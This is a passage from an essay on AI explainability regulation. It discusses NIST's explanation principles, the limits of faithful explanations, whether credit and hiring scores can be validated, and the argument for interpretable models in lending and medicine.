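- knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

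NIST distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A lender may be right that an applicant would not repay and still give her a false account of how its model reached that conclusion. According to NIST's report, established measures exist for decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

The knowledge limits principle comes closest of these rules to requiring an admission of doubt. In NIST's example, a system that identifies birds should decline to answer when given a picture of an apple or a photograph that is too blurry. The principle concerns confidence in the output, not in the explanation. A network may assign a 99 per cent probability to a picture showing a sparrow while researchers have little idea whether their account of how it reached that answer is correct. None of the rules described here explicitly requires an organisation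 to state how likely its explanation is to be right.

### Whether rules should assume incomplete faithfulness

Existing rules require much less than a complete explanation. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, the Court of Justice rejects a description of every step, and Article 86 refers to the main elements of a decision. Suzuki and Wang use their theorem to argue that rules should be written on the assumption that explanations are never completely faithful. Because these laws don't require completeness, the theorem does not show that they require something impossible.

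The premise could do harm if regulators took it to excuse inaccurate explanations as well as incomplete ones. "You were refused partly because you have no savings" is incomplete but can be true. Suzuki and Wang also suggest surrogate models as one solution, but a surrogate can give an applicant a false reason. A better rule would let a lender leave things out but require everything it says to be true of the model.

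### What a score measures

Even a completely faithful explanation concerns only the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that such an explanation cannot show that a score measures what an organisation says it measures. Its main example is an employer whose system predicts how long people will stay in a job. If the employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence, disclosing the whole computation would not show whether that interpretation is right, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers.

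The argument is about identification, meaning whether unlimited evidence of the same kind could single out one explanation. Suppose a lender's records contain only addresses and repayments, and 30 of every 100 borrowers with a new address fail to repay. Those 30 may be careless with money, or they may be careful people who lost their jobs. Both explanations predict exactly the same records, so a million more records of the same kind would not help decide between them.

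In general, let *p*(*o*) be the share of people with the recorded facts *o*, and let *q*(*z*|*o*) be the share of those people who have a hidden trait *z*, such as carelessness. The share with both is

*p*(*o*) × *q*(*z*|*o*)

For each *o*, the shares *q*(*z*|*o*) add up to 1 over all possible traits, so the total is always *p*(*o*). Changing *q* therefore does not change what the records should look like, so the records cannot determine *q* unless some further assumption restricts it.

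Researchers face a similar problem with rival accounts of a network's internal steps, but they can rule some out by intervening in the network. No experiment on the model can help the lender, because the missing fact is about the borrowers. The lender would need new evidence, such as employment records, or a well-supported assumption that excludes one of the explanations.

An explanation could also claim less, for example only that "people with these records fail to repay 30 per cent of the time". That may be a sound forecast even if nobody knows why. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a decision would be justified under every explanation that remains possible. Refusing a loan because of the forecast might pass that test, but calling the applicant irresponsible would not.

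This makes the argument less damaging to lenders than to employers who claim to measure character. But a lender has repayment records only for people who received loans. To forecast repayment for the kinds of people it has always refused, the lender must make an assumption that it cannot test with those records.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that organisations prepare a "Validity Case" for each important claim, stating the evidence for it, the uses it supports and what will happen if the evidence fails. Article 10 of the AI Act already covers part of this, namely assumptions about what data measure. For credit scoring, that article is among the provisions postponed to December 2027.

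### Allowing only interpretable models

Rudin and other critics of post hoc explanation recommend using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, which would avoid the validation problem. A lender that can read its reasons directly from the model has no approximation to validate, and a regulator can check the same rule that the applicant receives. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* reports that scorecards and similar models remain the default in consumer lending because regulators can validate them line by line.

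The case for using readable models is strong in lending. The law already requires lenders to give accurate reasons, and readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. A lender that used one would lose little accuracy and could be far more certain of the reasons it gives. It would still have to choose how to rank those reasons, since the two methods in Regulation B can produce different rankings even for a simple scorecard.

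People can also misinterpret a model whose weights are easy to read. Suppose a university predicts students' marks from an admissions test. Each extra test point really adds 1 mark, and each step up in the quality of a student's school adds 2. If students with one more test point come from schools that are half a step better on average, a model that leaves out school quality will give each test point a weight of 1 + (2 × 0.5), or 2, half of which reflects the school. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a university which treats such a prediction as a measure of a student's capacity to learn would penalise people for having attended a poor school.

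A general ban on black boxes would be harder to justify in medicine. Mukundan and colleagues cite a system that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors can define the disease by signs visible in the eye, and the system's results agreed closely with specialists' diagnoses. That is good evidence of what its output measures, although nobody can read the network's calculation as a short rule. Mukundan and colleagues would still want the system tested in the clinics that plan to use it, but a general ban would exclude it however well it did in those tests.
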